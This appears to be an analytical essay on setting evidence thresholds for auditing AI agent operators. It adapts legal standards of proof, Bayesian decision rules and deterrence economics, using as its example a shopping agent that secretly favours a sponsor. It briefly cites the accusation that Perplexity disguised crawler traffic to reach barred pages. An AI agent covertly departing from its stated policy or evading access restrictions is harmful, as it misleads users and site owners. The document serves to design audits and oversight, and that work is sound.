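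Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, builds a similar objection into the costs. He leaves out the benefits to society of deterring or locking up offenders, and counts only injustice in the defendant's own case. Convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one are both unjust, but only the conviction also inflicts undeserved punishment, so it is always the greater injustice and the threshold is always above 50%. That would rule out the threshold of 17 in the first row of the table, because an operator with exactly 17 sponsored recommendations has only a 26% chance of having deviated. Tribe, in *Trial by Mathematics*, went further, arguing that mathematical methods conflict too deeply with other values of the trial for courts to use them generally.

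Günther's argument applies better to public exposure, which punishes the operator, than to a marketplace quietly sending its shoppers elsewhere for a week. A marketplace can reasonably pause an agent briefly without believing that the agent has probably deviated, as long as the pause doesn't label the operator a cheat.

The usual reply to the case for caps is that any cap implies a judgment about how bad a false accusation is relative to a missed deviation. At a 5% base rate, a 1% cap minimizes expected harm only if a false accusation is between 0.7 and 1.6 times as bad as a missed deviation. At a 1% base rate, the same cap makes sense only if a false accusation is less than a third as bad as a miss. The conventional 5% cap gives a threshold of 16. At a 5% base rate, this treats a missed deviation as 6 to 13 times as bad as a false accusation, and few auditors who adopt the convention would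 defend that ratio. An auditor can set the cap to zero only by accusing no one, and missed deviations also affect innocent parties, because deviating agents mislead users.

The reply shows that an auditor can't avoid weighing the two errors, but not that honest operators' risk should depend on how other operators behave. An auditor can respect both points by calculating the threshold from costs, then raising it if honest operators' risk of accusation exceeds a fixed cap. Where missed deviations are five times as costly as false accusations, costs alone give a threshold of 17, and a 1% cap raises it to 19. Per 1,000 operators, the higher threshold spares about 17 honest ones from accusation and misses about 8 more deviating ones. People can debate that tradeoff in public more easily than a bare significance level.

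### When to gather more evidence

So far the auditor has had only two options, to accuse or do nothing. Neyman and Pearson noted that an investigator may also "remain in doubt", which for an auditor usually means paying for more evidence.

Suppose a further investigation costs *c* and settles the question completely. It is better than doing nothing if *c* is less than the expected cost of a missed deviation, and better than accusing if *c* is less than the expected cost of a false accusation. With *p* for the probability of deviation, both hold when

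$$\frac{c}{C_M} < p < 1-\frac{c}{C_F}$$

In the five-to-one case, if an investigation costs a fifth as much as a missed deviation (about $60,000, the top of the earlier range for a private query), investigating is the best choice when the probability of deviation is between 20% and 96%. At a 5% base rate, the auditor should do nothing at 16 or fewer sponsored recommendations, investigate at 17 to 22, and accuse without investigating only at 23 or more.

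The auditor would then investigate about 49 of every 1,000 operators, and the total cost would fall from 34 units to 21. Almost no honest operator would face an accusation, but about 22 of the 49 would be honest and would have to go through an investigation they didn't deserve.

Most new evidence leaves some doubt, so the auditor has to add the expected cost of the remaining mistakes to *c*. Suppose the log has 20 sponsored recommendations, which makes the probability of deviation 77%. In the five-to-one case, this is not quite enough to accuse, and doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.77 units. With a second log of 200 independent decisions, the auditor should accuse if 16 or more are sponsored recommendations. This lowers the expected cost of mistakes to 0.16 units. The second log is worth collecting if it costs less than about 0.6 units, or roughly $180,000, including the harm the agent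 does in the meantime. For an agent that makes 100,000 comparisons a week, the auditor could collect another 200 within minutes, so the main expense would be labelling them.

If the first log had contained only 12 sponsored recommendations, the second would be a waste of money. The probability of deviation would be under 1%, so even a perfect investigation could save less than 0.01 units.

The cost of gathering further evidence also varies from case to case. Kaplow points out that one investigation may need a single witness and another an exhaustive search of a huge organisation's documents. No single likelihood ratio can serve as the threshold for investigating, because it can make sense to pursue a weaker case and drop a stronger one if the weaker case is much cheaper to resolve.

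Some automated systems have to decide at once. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, study models that score inputs from 0 to 1 for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to allow a message. With no person available to consult, the system blocks anything it is unsure about. The aim is to allow as many messages as possible while capping the share of allowed messages that are harmful. (For an auditor, the equivalent would be capping the share of cleared operators that had deviated, which is not the same as capping false accusations.)

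Simple methods of choosing the threshold, such as treating the scores as probabilities, exceeded the cap in about half of the settings tested. A method that first tested each candidate threshold statistically on labelled examples exceeded it in 7.8% of settings. An auditor whose probability of deviation comes from a model's score would face the same problem, because the cost rule gives the right threshold only if the probabilities are right.

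### Declaring the trade-off for each rule

An operator's stated policy usually contains several rules, and the harm from an error differs between them. Besanson (2026) proposes *SARC*, a design for software that checks an agent's actions as it works. Under this design, whoever deploys the agent should declare an "operating point" for each rule before the agent runs. This setting determines how often the check blocks valid actions and how often it lets violations through. Besanson treats a rule without one as incomplete, because whoever writes the code would otherwise make the choice by default.

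The proposal sorts rules into three classes. Hard rules forbid an action, and their checks should err toward blocking too much. Soft rules permit violations but penalize them, so the threshold should match the harm a violation causes. Escalation rules send the decision to a person. Their threshold depends on how many cases the staff can handle, because people who receive too many alerts stop reading them carefully.

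Besanson chooses the setting that minimises the combined expected cost of wrongly blocked actions, missed violations and escalations. In his example, a wrongly blocked action costs 1 unit, an escalation 5 and a missed violation 100. Letting wrongly blocked actions rise from 1% to 5% of all actions adds 4 units of cost per hundred actions. If escalations stay the same, the increase is worthwhile when it prevents more than 0.04 missed violations per hundred actions.

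Escalation is SARC's way of gathering more evidence, and it has a deadline. In a sample specification for a purchasing agent, any order of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a manager, and the system refuses the order if nobody answers. In Besanson's simulation of such an agent, 1,000 orders produced about 160 escalations, or about 16 hours of staff time at six minutes each. The simulation compares places to put the checks and does not test whether the declared trade-offs are good.

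Writing down the trade-off in advance would also help audits, since an auditor who picks a threshold after seeing the log can convict or clear anyone near the line. But the tolerances have to be achievable. The sample specification allows no errors of either kind when checking whether a supplier has passed identity checks, which is reasonable because the supplier's record contains the answer. It allows 5% false positives and 2% false negatives for a soft limit on spending. An auditor could not meet both of those figures for the shopping agent with 200 decisions, because keeping false accusations below 5% of honest operators means missing at least 14% of deviating ones. The auditor would have to obtain a longer log or declare a looser tolerance.

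## Translating standards of proof into error rates

The cost rule needs figures that many auditors won't have. A contract or a platform's rules could instead use a standard of proof from the courts, which sets how convinced a decision-maker must be before ruling against someone. For example, a marketplace might reserve the right to expose any operator whose agent it finds, by a preponderance of the evidence, to have broken its stated policy. An operator can't work out its risk of being falsely accused from that clause alone. With the shopping agent's log of 200 decisions, the same clause could lead the marketplace to accuse 7.8% of honest operators or 0.12% of them, depending on how many other operators deviate.

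### The three standards as probabilities

Most civil cases in common-law countries are decided on the preponderance of the evidence, which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities. In *The civil standard of proof*, Schweizer (2013) quotes an American model instruction under which jurors decide whether a claim is "more likely so than not so". He also quotes the English judge Lord Denning, who said that a party succeeds if the tribunal thinks its case more probable than not and fails if the probabilities are equal. Both definitions require a posterior probability above 50%.

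Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which is a stricter standard than "more likely than not". Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, illustrates the difference with a sometimes unreliable friend who has promised to come for a beer at seven. It can be reasonable to doubt that the friend will turn up even when it is more likely than not that they will. The "clear and convincing evidence" standard lies between the two. American courts use it in some weightier civil cases, such as civil fraud or committing someone to hospital against their will.

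Scholars who quantify the higher standards of proof usually put clear and convincing evidence at 75% to 80% and proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 90% or 95%. Courts seldom give numbers. One federal appeals court has described the criminal standard as 90% or higher, but Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, cites several rulings against quantifying it, including one in which Connecticut's highest court said that numerical analogies dilute a constitutional protection. Many judges may not have a number in mind. A judge in New York informally surveyed his federal colleagues, and their answers showed no real understanding of what probability the criminal standard corresponds to, according to Schachtman Law's *Reinventing the Burden of Proof*. Pi, Parisi and Luppi, in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, urge courts to give jurors a percentage.

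Judges may also apply a different standard from the one they claim to use. Swiss civil courts officially require the judge to be fully convinced, and legal writers who put a number on this set it above 90%. Swiss judges and judicial clerks named a high threshold when Schweizer asked them directly. But when he compared how convinced they were by a civil claim with whether they would grant it, they were as likely to grant it as not when they were only 63% convinced. An operator that signs a contract naming a standard of proof can't be sure what probability an arbitrator will apply.

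### How the base rate enters every standard

Suppose, as Kaplow does for illustration, that clear and convincing evidence means a probability above 75% and proof beyond a reasonable doubt a probability above 90%. As odds, these are 3 to 1 and 9 to 1, while preponderance is 1 to 1. With *m* for the required odds, Bayes' rule turns each standard into a likelihood-ratio threshold:

$$LR(e) > m\times\frac{P(S)}{P(D)}$$

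This is the earlier cost rule with *m* in place of the cost ratio. A platform that adopts the preponderance standard therefore treats the two errors as equally bad, whether the sanction is a week's pause or public exposure. Kaplow criticises the standard for ignoring consequences in this way.

All three standards depend on the base rate through the fraction on the right, although Kaplow argues that the best threshold for deterrence does not depend on it. The table gives the number of sponsored recommendations, out of 200, at which the auditor would accuse the agent.

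| Base rate | Preponderance (above 50%) | Clear and convincing (above 75%) | Beyond a reasonable doubt (above 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 16 | 18 |
| 20% | 17 | 18 | 20 |
| 5% | 19 | 20 | 22 |
| 1% | 21 | 23 | 24 |

Where 1% of operators deviate, preponderance requires 21 sponsored recommendations. Where half of them do, 18 are enough to prove deviation beyond a reasonable doubt. The name of the standard is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence the auditor needs, and a worse one to how often it will be wrong:

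| Base rate | Accuse at or above, under preponderance | False-accusation rate | Missed-deviation rate | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 7.8% | 9.3% | 8% |
| 20% | 17 | 2.4% | 20.7% | 11% |
| 5% | 19 | 0.58% | 37.2% | 15% |
| 1% | 21 | 0.12% | 55.9% | 21% |

The auditor applies the same standard to the same kind of log in every row. Even so, an honest operator's risk of accusation falls more than sixtyfold from the top row to the bottom, while a deviating operator's chance of escaping accusation rises sixfold.

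Lengthening the log to 400 decisions mainly reduces missed deviations. With a 5% base rate, preponderance then means accusing at 33 or more sponsored recommendations. The false-accusation rate falls slightly, from 0.58% to about 0.4%, while the missed-deviation rate falls from 37% to about 10%.

### Blackstone's ratio

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Many lawyers have taken this to mean that jurors should convict only if they are at least 91% certain of guilt, since odds of 10 to 1 equal a probability of 10/11. They have also expected a court that follows this rule to acquit about ten guilty people for each innocent person it convicts.

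The 91% threshold follows if Blackstone's ratio means that a false conviction does ten times as much harm as a false acquittal. Günther derives the same figure for murder by treating a false conviction as ten times as unjust. But the threshold won't necessarily produce ten false acquittals per false conviction, just as treating a false accusation as five times as bad as a missed deviation did not produce five missed deviations per false accusation. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) shows that a 91% threshold can produce any ratio of false acquittals to false convictions, depending on how accurate juries are and how many defendants are guilty.

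The shopping auditor can check this. If half of all operators deviate, a 91% threshold means accusing at 18 sponsored recommendations, and the auditor misses about 24 deviating operators for each honest one it accuses. If 5% deviate, it accuses at 22 and misses about 71 for each honest one it accuses. If 95% deviate, it accuses at 14 and misses about 8.

The ratio can even reverse. Suppose 97% of operators deviate and the log holds only 20 decisions. An agent with no sponsored recommendations in its log still has a 92% probability of deviating, because 20 decisions are too few to outweigh the base rate. The auditor would accuse everyone, so out of 1,000 operators it would falsely accuse 30 and miss none.

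An auditor could aim for a ten-to-one ratio of errors directly, but DeKay thinks wanting a fixed ratio is the real mistake. In the shopping example, with a 50% base rate, the threshold that comes closest to ten to one is 17 sponsored recommendations, and an operator that just reaches it has an 87% probability of having deviated. With a 5% base rate, the threshold is 20 and the probability is 77%. With a 95% base rate, they are 14 and 93%. The auditor would therefore expose some operators at 77% when the base rate is 5% and spare others at 86% when it is 95%, although the harm from each kind of mistake is the same at both base rates.

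A higher standard of proof does at least shift errors away from false convictions and toward false acquittals. In a 1970 Supreme Court case, Justice Harlan wrote that trying criminal cases on a preponderance of the evidence would free fewer guilty people and convict far more innocent ones. DeKay points out that Harlan claimed only that a lower standard reduces the ratio of false acquittals to false convictions, although critics read him as promising a particular ratio.

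Much of the confusion comes from treating four different quantities as the same. The table gives their values when a false accusation does ten times as much harm as a missed deviation and 5% of operators deviate.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cost ratio | Harm from one false accusation, relative to one missed deviation | 10 |
| Posterior threshold | Probability of deviation needed to accuse | 91% |
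| Error rates | Share of honest operators accused; share of deviating operators missed | 0.05%; 64.8% |
| Ratio of error counts | Missed deviations for each false accusation | 71 |

If only mistakes do harm, the harm of a false accusation relative to that of a missed violation determines how high the posterior probability of a violation must be before the auditor accuses, but not the error rates. The base rate affects the ratio of false accusations to missed violations in two ways, because it changes both the count at which the auditor accuses and how many operators are compliant or noncompliant.

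A posterior threshold directly limits the share of accusations that are false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If the probabilities are right and nobody is accused below 91%, no more than 9% of accusations should be false on average. In the example, the figure is about 2.5% because most accused operators are well above the threshold.

*The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008) proposes replacing Blackstone's ratio with a comparison between an innocent person's risk of false conviction and the risk of becoming the victim of someone a court wrongly acquitted. For the shopping agent at a 5% base rate and a threshold of 19, an honest operator has a 0.58% risk of false accusation. If users are spread evenly across operators, a user has about a 1.9% chance of relying on a deviating agent that the audit missed. These figures are more useful to a platform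 than a ratio of error counts because they show the risk each side accepts.

### What preponderance does guarantee

Kaye (1987), in *Apples and Oranges*, defends preponderance as the standard that minimises the total number of errors. The only mistake an auditor can make on a given log is to accept the wrong explanation. Accepting the more probable explanation minimises the chance of that mistake on each log, and therefore the expected total across all logs.

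Kaye was answering a proposal by Neil Cohen, another legal scholar, to interpret the preponderance standard as requiring the two error rates to be equal. Kaye's example is a dispute over which of two machines made a batch of computer chips. Half of the worse machine's chips work, compared with 60% of the better machine's, and the worse machine makes twice as many batches. The seller wants to show that the batch came from the better machine and has tested 100 chips.

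A rule that caps false findings for the seller at 5% requires 58 working chips and errs in 15% of all cases. A rule that makes the two error rates roughly equal requires 55 working chips and errs in 16% of cases. The preponderance standard requires a likelihood ratio above 2, because the odds start at two to one against the better machine, and errs in 14% of cases.

The differences are larger for the shopping agent, because deviation is rarer. If 5% of operators deviate, preponderance produces about 24 errors per 1,000 operators. A 5% cap on false accusations, which allows a threshold of 16, produces about 49. A threshold of 15, where the error rates are closest to equal, produces about 79, which is more than the 50 that would result from never accusing anyone.

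The guarantee depends on the probabilities being right. If the auditor believes that 20% of operators deviate when only 5% do, it will set the threshold at 17 and make about 33 errors per 1,000 instead of 24. Kaye also assumes that the two errors are equally serious. That is a common view of civil lawsuits, where any money one side wrongly loses goes to the other, but a false exposure can destroy business that nobody else gains. A platform that considers a false exposure worse than a missed deviation has no reason to minimise the total number of errors.

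### Whether legal standards are probabilities at all

Some legal scholars think courts don't use probability thresholds. Under Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo's theory of relative plausibility, a court compares the parties' explanations and accepts the one that best accounts for the evidence.

One argument against treating the preponderance standard as a 50% probability threshold concerns claims with several parts. Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity depended on at least two facts: that the disguised traffic was Perplexity's, and that it reached pages whose owners had barred it. Suppose each had a probability of 70% and they were independent. Each would pass the preponderance standard, but the probability that both were true would be 49%. Common-law courts arguably treat a case as proved once each part is proved, which a 50% threshold for the whole case can't explain.

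Cheng tries to reconcile the two sides by treating preponderance as a comparison of probabilities. The accuser wins if its story is more probable than the defendant's, whether or not it passes 50%. This gives the same result as a 50% threshold when one of two stories must be true, as when the only question is whether a driver was speeding. With two disputed facts, the accuser's story, at 49%, is compared separately with three alternatives: only the first fact is true (21%), only the second is (21%), or neither is (9%). It is more probable than each of them, so the accuser wins.

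The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a reply by Rafal Urbaniak, who objects that the defendant could argue just that the two facts aren't both true, which has a probability of 51%. This objection is decisive for an auditor because the accusation is false under all three alternatives, so an auditor who followed Cheng's rule here would be wrong slightly more often than right.

Comparing explanations is still useful before anyone calculates a probability. Suppose the shopping agent's log has 18 sponsored recommendations, and the operator replies that the sponsor cut its prices that month, so an agent ranking on merit would have put it first in 8% of comparisons. The log is 14 times as probable under deviation as under the usual 5% rate, but almost exactly as probable under the 8% rate the operator claims as under deviation. The count can't distinguish deviation from the operator's explanation,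 so the auditor has to find out whether prices fell.

Schachtman Law objects that Cheng's comparison puts a burden on the accused, who may legally say nothing and only attack the accuser's evidence. Cheng answers that the jury can construct the best story for a silent defendant. An auditor can do the same, starting from the stated policy. But an operator should still be able to defeat an accusation by showing that the auditor mislabelled the recommendations, without having to explain the count. Schachtman Law also claims that a silent defendant's story would have a probability of zero, which would make the ratio undefined. This is wrong, because an honest explanation doesn't become impossible when nobody offers it.

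Cheng's treatment of the base rate is a more serious problem. He suggests that civil courts start both parties at even odds for fairness, so the accuser wins whenever the likelihood ratio is above 1. He acknowledges that this makes courts ignore base rates and reduces their accuracy. Under this rule, the shopping auditor's threshold is 15 no matter how few operators deviate. At a 5% base rate, 62% of the accusations would be false.

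Cheng reads the criminal standard as a cap on the share of innocent people who are convicted, such as 5%. At a 5% base rate, that cap is looser than preponderance for the shopping auditor. It allows an accusation at 16 sponsored recommendations, while preponderance requires 19, and about half of the accusations it allows would be false. The cap would have to be far below 5% to give honest operators the protection people associate with a criminal trial.

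Ignoring the base rate does prevent one kind of injustice. At a base rate of 95%, an auditor who applies the 91% threshold would accuse an operator with exactly 14 sponsored recommendations, even though that log is slight evidence in the operator's favour. Legal scholars have long debated similar cases, the best known of which involves a woman run down by a bus. Most people think she should lose her case against the Blue Bus Company if her only evidence is that it operates 80% of the buses in town.

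Kaye's explanation is that the plaintiff could probably have found better evidence easily, and her failure to do so counts against her. The same reasoning applies to an auditor who can collect another 200 decisions within minutes but doesn't. A platform can follow it by refusing to accuse any agent unless the evidence in the log itself favors deviation, however high the base rate.

### What a contract or platform rule should specify

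A rule can avoid most of these problems by stating the test. The marketplace could say that it will examine 200 independent comparisons, label them by a published method, and find a deviation if the agent puts the sponsor's product first in 19 or more. It could add that, with this test, it will accuse about 0.6% of operators whose agents put the sponsor's product first 5% of the time, and miss about 37% of those whose agents do so 10% of the time. Neither figure depends on how other operators behave, so an honest operator can work out its risk before signing.

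The rule should also specify how large a deviation the test should detect. An agent that recommends the sponsor 7% of the time would pass this test about 89% of the time, and customers who knew only that it had passed might think it had kept to 5%. If logs vary in length, the rule can set the threshold as a likelihood ratio, and the auditor can publish the count and error rates for each length.

Estimating what share of the findings will be correct still requires a base rate, so the marketplace should publish its estimate of that rate and say where it came from. If the estimate is very uncertain, the marketplace can borrow an idea from *Reasonable Doubt and Reasonable Priors*, which proposes that a criminal court acquit if even one reasonable starting probability of guilt leaves doubt. If base rates from 1% to 20% all seem reasonable, an auditor using the 90% standard would accuse at 24 sponsored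 recommendations, the threshold for a 1% base rate. However, that threshold misses about 80% of deviating operators.

A named standard is still useful for questions that have no measurable error rate, such as whether a log is genuine, who ran the agent, or whether the sponsor cut its prices. For these questions, the parties should specify in the contract which standard applies, what probability they take it to mean, and which side loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. This is especially important between American and German companies, because German civil courts, like Swiss ones, generally require full conviction where American courts accept a preponderance of the evidence.

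All of this has to be settled before the audit, for the reason the US Supreme Court gave in a 1982 decision that DeKay quotes. The parties must know at the outset how the risk of error will be allocated, so the standard of proof "necessarily must be calibrated in advance".

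## Allowing for operators who respond to the threshold

When a marketplace publishes its test in advance, operators can work out whether deviating would be profitable, and honest operators can work out whether offering their service is worth the risk of a false accusation. The thresholds so far don't account for either response because they treat the number of deviating operators as given. An auditor who wants to prevent deviations as well as catch them needs a different calculation.

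### Why both errors weaken deterrence

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a sponsor pays the shopping agent's operator $2 per recommendation and the deviation adds 5,000 sponsored recommendations a week. The operator then earns an extra $10,000 a week, or $260,000 over the 26 weeks between audits. Let *g* be this gain, and let *s* be the sanction, meaning everything the operator loses if the auditor accuses it: the fine, the cost of answering the charge and the lost customers. Let *F* be the false-accusation rate and *M* the missed-deviation rate.

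An honest operator loses *Fs* per audit on average, and a deviating one loses (1 − *M*)*s*. Following the stated policy is the better choice when

$$g < s\,(1-M-F)$$

The expression in brackets is the difference between an operator's chance of being accused when it deviates and its chance when it is honest. Missed deviations reduce this difference because a deviating operator may escape the sanction. False accusations also reduce it, because an operator that may be sanctioned even if it is honest loses less by deviating. An extra percentage point of either error weakens deterrence by the same amount.

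For a given sanction, the auditor deters most by making this difference as large as possible. Lowering the threshold from 16 sponsored recommendations to 15 adds accusations against operators with exactly 15, a count found in 5.0% of deviating logs and 3.4% of honest ones, so the difference grows by 1.6 points. Lowering it further to 14 adds 3.6% of deviating logs and 5.2% of honest ones, so the difference shrinks. A lower threshold helps deterrence as long as the likelihood ratio of the added logs is above one. For the shopping agent, the best threshold for deterrence alone is 15, where the difference is 83 points.

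*Deterrence vs Judicial Error* (Demougin and Fluet, 2004) derives the same result for accidents. In its model, people decide whether to make the effort to be careful, and after an accident a court judges from imperfect evidence whether they were. People have the strongest incentive to be careful if the court holds them liable whenever the accident and the other evidence, taken together, are more probable if they were careless than if they were careful. *Preponderance of Evidence* (Demougin and Fluet, 2002) had found that the preponderance standard gives the strongest incentives even when the parties have unequal access to evidence and distort it.

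This version of preponderance leaves out the base rate. Demougin and Fluet assume that the court starts from even odds and excludes evidence of propensity, such as a doctor's negligence on other occasions, a reputation for carelessness, or a study showing that doctors of one sex are less careful. An auditor would have to ignore how many operators deviate and whether this one has done so before. If 5% of operators deviate and the auditor includes that base rate, preponderance requires 19 sponsored recommendations, and the difference in accusation rates is only 62 points.

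Relying on evidence of propensity weakens incentives because an operator cannot change that evidence by behaving well now. If the auditor accuses operators with bad reputations on weak evidence, those operators may face the sanction however they behave. If the auditor demands overwhelming evidence against operators with good reputations, they can deviate from their stated policies fairly safely.

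If a threshold of 15 deterred every operator, the auditor would still accuse 7.8% of them, and every accusation would be false. Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof* that a legal system with perfect deterrence and rare mistakes has no correct findings of liability. An auditor who saw this record and stopped accusing anyone would give operators a reason to deviate again, so the auditor has to commit to the threshold in advance. The penalty would also have to be a fine or a forfeited deposit, because customers who knew that every accused operator was honest would have no reason to leave.

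Demougin and Fluet also consider a society that dislikes judicial errors for their own sake. It gives up some deterrence to reduce errors, and the base rate matters again. In the shopping example, thresholds of 14 and 16 both give a difference of about 81 points, so they deter about equally well. When most operators are honest, a threshold of 16 leads to fewer errors because it results in only a third as many false accusations.

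### Adding the honest activity that accusations discourage

An honest operator that fears a false accusation can shut down, or it can be more cautious than its policy requires. At a threshold of 15, the shopping agent's honest operator has a 7.8% risk of being accused in each audit. It could cut this risk to about 0.1% by having the agent recommend the sponsor's products in 3% of comparisons instead of 5%, but shoppers would then miss the best product in 2% of comparisons. At a threshold of 21, the risk is 0.12% without any change, so the operator has little reason to distort its rankings.

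Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, builds this chilling into the choice of threshold. Suppose the auditor lowers the threshold slightly, so that it now also accuses operators whose logs show evidence *e*. The expected sanction rises by *s* × *P(e | D)* for deviating operators and by *s* × *P(e | S)* for honest ones. Suppose each extra dollar of expected sanction deters *n<sub>D</sub>* deviations and chills *n<sub>S</sub>* honest acts. Society gains *G* from each deviation deterred, which is the harm avoided minus the operator's own lost gain, and loses *L* from each honest act chilled. The lower threshold is an improvement if

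$$n_D\,G\,s\,P(e\mid D) > n_S\,L\,s\,P(e\mid S)$$

Dividing both sides by *n<sub>D</sub> G s P(e | S)* gives Kaplow's rule as a likelihood ratio:

$$LR(e) > \frac{n_S\,L}{n_D\,G}$$

The threshold is the total loss from discouraging honest acts divided by the total gain from deterring deviations. Each total is the number of acts prevented times the loss or gain from each, and both numbers assume the same increase in the expected sanction.

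Kaplow gives an example in which a lower threshold raises the expected sanction for a harmful act from 100 to 110. The people it deters would have gained about 105 each from an act that does 300 of harm, so society gains about 195 per act deterred. The expected sanction for benign acts rises from 10 to 12, and society loses about 11 for each one chilled. The change is worthwhile unless it chills more than about eighteen benign acts for each harmful act it deters. If the expected sanction for benign acts had instead risen from 60 to 62, society would lose about 61 per chilled act, and the limit would be about three to one.

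The loss per chilled act is small in the first case because benign acts in Kaplow's model benefit only the people who commit them. Anyone who is deterred by an expected sanction of 11 had little to gain. An AI service also benefits its users, who lose out if an operator with thin profits leaves the market, so *L* should include their loss.

The rule needs another adjustment for AI operators. In Kaplow's main model, people who give up a harmful act do nothing instead, and so escape scrutiny. An operator that stops deviating usually keeps running its agent, and the auditor may still falsely accuse it. Lowering the threshold therefore raises the cost of deviating, compared with honesty, by only *s* × [*P(e | D)* − *P(e | S)*]. Putting this into the comparison changes the rule to

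$$LR(e) > 1+\frac{n_S\,L}{n_D\,G}$$

Without chilling, the required likelihood ratio is 1, as in Demougin and Fluet's model. If chilling matters as much as deterrence, the required ratio is 2 and the shopping auditor should accuse at 16. If chilling matters ten times as much, the required ratio is 11 and the auditor should accuse at 18.

An auditor will rarely know *n<sub>S</sub>* or *n<sub>D</sub>* with any precision. Kaplow concedes this, but notes that applying the preponderance standard requires much the same information when people respond to the threshold, because the base rate then depends on how many people the threshold deters and chills.

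### Why the base rate drops out

Neither version of the rule contains the base rate, the share of operators that currently deviate, because a change in the threshold matters only if it changes what operators do. If a thousand honest operators are so profitable that they would carry on whether their risk of accusation was 0.6% or 1.2%, the higher risk has no chilling effect on them. Operators whose gains from deviating far exceed any possible sanction don't affect the choice of threshold either. The choice depends on how many operators are close to changing their minds, and the base rate is a poor guide to that.

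Base rates matter again if the sanction itself destroys value. The basic model treats the sanction as a payment, so whatever the operator loses, someone else receives. In a false exposure, some of what the operator loses benefits no one, so the total loss depends on how many honest operators the auditor examines. Kaplow shows that this loss can justify either a higher or a lower threshold. A higher threshold lowers each operator's risk of sanction, but it also encourages more harmful and benign acts, so more operators face that risk.

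For the same reason, raising the threshold can lower the posterior probability of deviation for a log that just meets it. Suppose that at a threshold of 17 there are 100 honest shopping agents and 50 deviating ones. A log with exactly 17 sponsored recommendations has a likelihood ratio of 6.6, so the odds of deviation are 3.3 to 1, a probability of 77%. The auditor then raises the threshold to 18, which halves the risk of false accusation. Two hundred honest operators that had found the risk slightly too high now enter the market, along with five more deviating ones. A log with exactly 18 sponsored recommendations has a likelihood ratio of 14, but with 300 honest agents and 55 deviating ones, the odds of deviation are about 2.6 to 1, a probability of 72%.

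The number of false accusations also rises, from about 2.4 per round of audits to 3.6, even though each honest operator is less likely to be accused. This happens whenever halving the risk more than doubles the number of honest operators. An auditor who counted only false accusations would think the change had failed, although it brought 200 honest services to the market.

These results assume that the auditor examines a random sample, but Cloudflare's investigation of Perplexity began with customer complaints. Kaplow finds that when harm triggers the investigation, a higher threshold can increase false accusations in another way. The higher threshold weakens deterrence, so there are more harmful acts, more investigations and more chances to accuse the wrong party.

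### Stricter thresholds with heavier sanctions

At a higher threshold, a deviating operator is less likely to be accused, so the sanction has to be larger to deter deviation. The table shows the smallest sanction that removes the gain from deviating, assuming every operator is audited.

| Accuse at or above | Difference in chance of accusation | Sanction needed to deter a gain *g* | Expected wrongful sanction per audit | The same two amounts for a gain of $260,000 |
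|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 83 points | 1.21*g* | 0.094*g* | $314,000 and $24,500 |
| 17 | 77 points | 1.30*g* | 0.031*g* | $338,000 and $8,100 |
| 19 | 62 points | 1.61*g* | 0.009*g* | $418,000 and $2,400 |
| 21 | 44 points | 2.27*g* | 0.003*g* | $591,000 and $700 |

Raising the threshold from 15 to 21 while keeping deterrence the same requires almost doubling the sanction, but it cuts an honest operator's expected loss by about 97%. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued for raising fines to save on enforcement. Kaplow adds that raising the sanction and the evidence threshold together reduces chilling, which makes heavy sanctions attractive even for minor harms.

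The $100,000 fine in the running example would not deter the $260,000 deviation at any threshold. Exposure would cost the operator $660,000 on the low estimate, including the fine, which is enough to deter the deviation at a threshold of 21 if the auditor checks every operator. If the auditor checks only one in ten, the sanction needed to deter it is ten times as large. At a threshold of 19, that is about $4.2 million, a fifth of what the company is worth.

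Auditing more often also strengthens deterrence. Suppose the auditor checks only some operators and uses a threshold of 19. Lowering the threshold to 15 would increase deterrence by a third, and so would checking a third more operators. Lowering the threshold would raise the share of checked honest operators who are falsely accused from 0.58% to 7.8%. Checking more operators would leave that share unchanged, so the number of false accusations would rise by only a third. As Kaplow explains, extra audits add both strong and weak cases, whereas a lower threshold adds only weak ones. Unlike lowering the threshold, though, extra audits cost money.

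The table also assumes that all operators gain the same amount from deviating, so a sanction deters either everyone or no one. If gains were spread evenly from zero to $500,000, a sanction of $418,000 would deter about 69% of operators at a threshold of 15, 52% at 19 and 37% at 21. The auditor would have to decide how much chilling to accept for more deterrence.

The second assumption is that operators are risk-neutral, so they care only about their average loss. Risk-averse operators fear a rare, ruinous sanction more than a frequent small one with the same average. A heavy sanction then deters more than the table suggests, but it also scares off a larger number of honest operators. Real offenders may instead respond less to heavy sanctions than the model predicts. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) draws on deterrence research in which the certainty of being caught matters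 more than the severity of the punishment. If that holds for operators, a sanction of 2.27*g* at a threshold of 21 deters less than one of 1.21*g* at 15.

A small fine can even increase violations. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) cites a study by Gneezy and Rustichini in which daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, because they treated the fine as a price for the extra time. A marketplace whose fine is well below the gain from deviating could have the same problem.

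### When the operator cannot pay

An operator can't lose more than it has. A small company may be worth less than the required fine, limited liability protects its owners' other assets, and a marketplace may be able to collect only the bond the operator posted. If the most the auditor can take is 1.4 times the gain, the highest threshold that deters the deviation is 17. If the limit is 1.25 times the gain, the highest is 16. Below 1.21 times, no threshold works with a log of 200 decisions.

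This largely reconciles the two views of the threshold. Demougin and Fluet assume that people cannot pay for all the harm they cause, and that some would remain undeterred even if courts made no mistakes. A court in that position must get as much deterrence as it can from the evidence, so it sets the threshold at a likelihood ratio of one. Kaplow's case for strict thresholds applies as long as the sanction can still be raised.

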